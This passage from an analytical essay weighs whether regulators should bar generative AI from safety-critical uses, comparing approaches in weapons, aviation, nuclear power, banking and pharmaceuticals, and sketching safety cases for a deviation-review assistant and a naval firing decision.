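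Her argument doesn't depend on these claims. It depends on the premise that nobody can predict which inputs will make the model fail. The maths problem supports this premise, since most of the wrong answers came when the fraction was 2/7. Better models fail less often, but their remaining failures are not necessarily easier to predict.

The case for extending the ban to all safety-critical systems is much weaker. Her definition would cover a deviation tool even if it only decided the order in which people read the full records, because it can injure someone indirectly. But a reviewer with two working days doesn't face the time pressure that makes supervision fail in combat. Her chart also plots systems by safety criticality and nondeterminism, with shading from negligible to significant risk, which is hard to reconcile with a single ban on everything that could hurt someone. Nondeterminism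 is a poor choice of axis, too, because a deterministic model can make the same fatal mistake every time it gets the same input.

Dai and colleagues accept her argument beyond weapons, but only where people cannot model, bound and monitor the rare failures. They mention Waymo's recall, disclosed in December 2025, over a software fault that could make its cars pass stopped school buses. They propose extending a system's autonomy in stages. Each stage requires signals that show whether the system is still safe, a preset response if a signal turns bad, and a named person who takes over.

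Alexander (2026), a safety researcher at the University of York, is closer to Cummings on direct control. In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, he says that letting a generative model control medical treatment or turn spoken instructions into a car's movements "could be extremely dangerous". He does not propose a permanent ban, but before such uses are allowed he wants laboratory research, standards shared across industries and new methods of safety analysis, which he expects to take a long time. For weapons, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) suggests defining the systems to regulate by how they behave rather than by the technology inside them.

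### What aviation and nuclear regulators close

Aviation regulators keep generative models out of some functions mainly through the evidence they require, without banning the models by name. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept DO-178C, a standard for airborne software. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect of a failure, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). For the most critical software, developers must trace every requirement to the code and all code back to a requirement. At level A, their tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

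A language model could satisfy the rule about tests without providing the assurance that the rule is meant to secure. The program that runs the model contains few decisions, so a handful of prompts might exercise nearly all of its code and still reveal almost nothing about the model's billions of parameters. Tracing is impossible because the parameters don't correspond to any written requirement.

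EASA and the FAA are both working on other methods for machine learning. EASA's 2024 concept paper covers models trained before use that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more advanced automation for later. The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes models fixed before use from those that keep learning, and recommends starting with lower-risk applications. Neither document gives developers an accepted way to use a language model to operate flight controls.

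DO-178C leaves many uses open to generative models. It sets no objectives for level E software, and an engineer may use a language model to draft even level A code. Developers must qualify a tool only if they rely on it in place of the usual verification. If they check the drafted code as they would a colleague's, the model's error rate affects how much work they have to redo, and the evidence for the aircraft's safety comes from the checks.

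Nuclear power is similar. In a joint paper of September 2024, the American, British and Canadian regulators considered AI in terms of the consequences of a failure and the system's autonomy, and did not prohibit any particular technique. But the systems that shut down a reactor must already meet strict requirements for reliability and independence, which a language model cannot realistically meet. Generative models can still be used for office work at a plant. In November 2024, the owner of California's Diablo Canyon plant announced a generative tool for searching its documents.

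The decision to launch nuclear weapons is closed to generative models for different reasons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that the US defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Presidents Biden and Xi also agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to start a launch. These commitments apply to every kind of AI, and better test results would not remove them.

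| Field | Closed to generative models | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, as Cummings proposes | Control, targeting and supervision of any weapon | Uses that cannot injure anyone, such as back-office work |
| Aviation, in practice | Airborne functions whose failure could endanger the aircraft | Software with no safety effect; drafts that engineers fully verify |
| Nuclear power, in practice | Shutting down and protecting the reactor | Document search and similar office work |
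| Nuclear launch | The decision itself, for all AI | Other functions, under their own rules |
| Medicines, under the draft Annex 22 | All critical GMP applications | Non-critical work with human review |
| US banking | No function | Any lawful use, under the bank's own controls |

### What the American banking guidance leaves out

US banking guidance on model risk excludes generative AI from its scope, but banks remain free to use the technology. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is the version for the banks it supervises.

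The guidance is itself a risk-management framework. A bank judges a model's importance by its purpose and how much business depends on it, then decides how rigorously to test it. Validation includes reviewing the model's design and comparing its outputs with what later happened. A bank normally validates a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need may use it sooner if it limits that use or monitors the model more closely.

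A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies give no other reason, and this one is weak, because novelty is a reason for tighter limits and closer monitoring. The same guidance takes that approach to models a bank has not finished validating. Banks therefore have detailed advice on validating a conventional statistical model that scores loan applicants, but only the footnote if they use a language model for the same job.

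The footnote does place one duty on banks, which is to use their own risk management and governance to determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that generative tools are not exempt, because the general expectations for banks apply to these tools too. Banks must also obey the law whatever tool they use, so a lender that uses a language model to help reject an applicant must still give that person the specific reasons.

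The practical gap is also smaller than it looks, because the guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers. Supervisors can act only on violations of law or on unsafe or unsound practices. Still, examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) argued that banks have to face the risks even if the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance.

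In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said that a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, would come "in the near future". On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and it does not appear to have come out by early December. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) lists a request for comment from September, but it concerns third-party risk.

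The OCC has meanwhile filled part of the gap by itself with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners published on 4 November. Following an executive order, the framework uses "super intelligence" as the new official name for AI. It suggests that controls could grow stricter as the consequences of a failure grow, regardless of the system's technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

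Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists reversibility among the factors a bank may consider and says that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. The framework is not binding, and most of its advice concerns what a bank "may" do. But the OCC expects to update it regularly, which suggests that rapid change is not a good reason to have no guidance.

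In September, a group representing state regulators, who supervise about 79 percent of American banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The same month, state attorneys general pressed Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies, which had left agentic AI out of their guidance all year (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

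### What exclusion costs

Barring a model from a task protects people only if whatever does the task instead is at least as safe. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 50 of every 100 difficult cases and a diagnostic system misdiagnoses 20. Patients would suffer less harm with the system unless its mistakes were, on average, at least 2.5 times as harmful as the doctors' mistakes.

A hospital would therefore have to find out how harmful each side's mistakes are, as well as how common. A test on 100 cases would also probably miss a fatal mistake that occurs once in 10,000 patients.

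In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians were right more often after seeing a model's answer. A ban on every medical use would give up such gains, even where a doctor can revise the diagnosis as new results arrive. But these gains do not justify letting a model start a dangerous treatment by itself.

A ban may also lead people to use the models secretly. A quality reviewer whose company forbids language models can paste a deviation record into a public chatbot at home and retype the summary. The company is then exposed to the model's errors without having a fixed version, a test report or a log. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that when the Pentagon bought chatbot assistants for its officers in 2025, many were already using such tools informally. This shows that unofficial use happens, but not how much of it a ban causes. The objection also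 has little force for physical control systems, because an operator could hardly connect a chatbot to a reactor's shutdown system without anyone noticing.

Critics of the draft Annex 22 also object that a single line between permitted and forbidden uses ignores degrees of risk. They are right about most uses. But companies that grade the risk of their own tools have a reason to grade it low, and a regulator may not have the staff to check every grade. Under a flat ban, a company cannot win approval by arguing that its tool is low-risk. A ban is therefore sensible where an unjustified approval would be disastrous and few legitimate uses would be lost, as with nuclear launch. Critical GMP applications are much more varied, so banning generative models from all of them would rule out far more legitimate uses.

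### Deciding one use at a time with a safety case

A regulator can avoid both a general ban and general permission by asking for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of British nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms have long had to produce them. The operator states the main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. It must also state its assumptions and explain why the evidence supports the claim, so that an assessor can look for the weakest step.

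Safety cases can fail badly when their writers already believe the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. An independent assessor therefore has to look for flaws in the argument. Alexander's warning about using generative AI in safety engineering also applies here. Much of the value of a hazard analysis is what engineers learn by doing it, and nobody can tell from the finished document whether they learned anything.

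Using a language model as a second reader of deviation records might be acceptable. A reviewer reads the full record and classifies the deviation before the model reads it. If the model proposes a higher class, another person reviews the record. The model can never lower a class. The main claim is that adding the model does not make a high-risk deviation more likely to go through with too low a class.

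| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model cannot lower a class or release a batch | Tests of the conventional software that controls permissions |
| Reviewers decide before they see the model's proposal | Time stamps, and software that hides the proposal until then |
| Reviewers do not become much less careful | Known high-risk records mixed into their normal work |
| The site can stop using the model at once | A rehearsal without it |

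The third claim is the weakest, because reviewers may relax once they know something will check their work. Suppose the site has 500 high-risk deviations a year, reviewers rate 5 percent of them too low, and the model catches half of those errors. The number that get through falls from 25 to about 12. If the reviewers' error rate then doubles to 10 percent, 25 get through again. The company could show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is still below 10 percent if reviewers misjudge no more than 12 of 200 known high-risk records. It would have to repeat the test, since reviewers may relax only after months, and check that the model does catch half of what they miss. If the model caught nothing, any loss of care would make the site less safe than before.

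The model's false alarms would take time to check but would not endanger patients directly. If it flagged 5 percent of the other 9,500 records and each flagged record took half an hour to reread, the site would spend about 240 hours a year on them.

A language model should not decide whether a warship fires at an approaching aircraft when there is no time for a person to intervene. To justify this use, the navy would mainly have to show that the model almost never fires at civilian aircraft. It could test the model on thousands of simulated approaches, but the results would apply only to situations like the simulated ones, and in a war the enemy helps to choose the situations. An enemy who learned what confuses the model would create more situations that confuse it. Learning from the model's mistakes in service would also be unacceptable, because every wrong decision to fire might kill hundreds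 of people.

The model's supporters could point out that people also make this mistake. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. But to show that the model would do better, the navy would need to know how often trained crews make mistakes in such encounters, and there have been far too few encounters to estimate that rate.

The navy could add a conventional interlock that permits firing only at objects too small to carry a person. The safety case for airliners would be much stronger, but it would depend on the sensors and the interlock, which engineers can test without predicting what the model will do.
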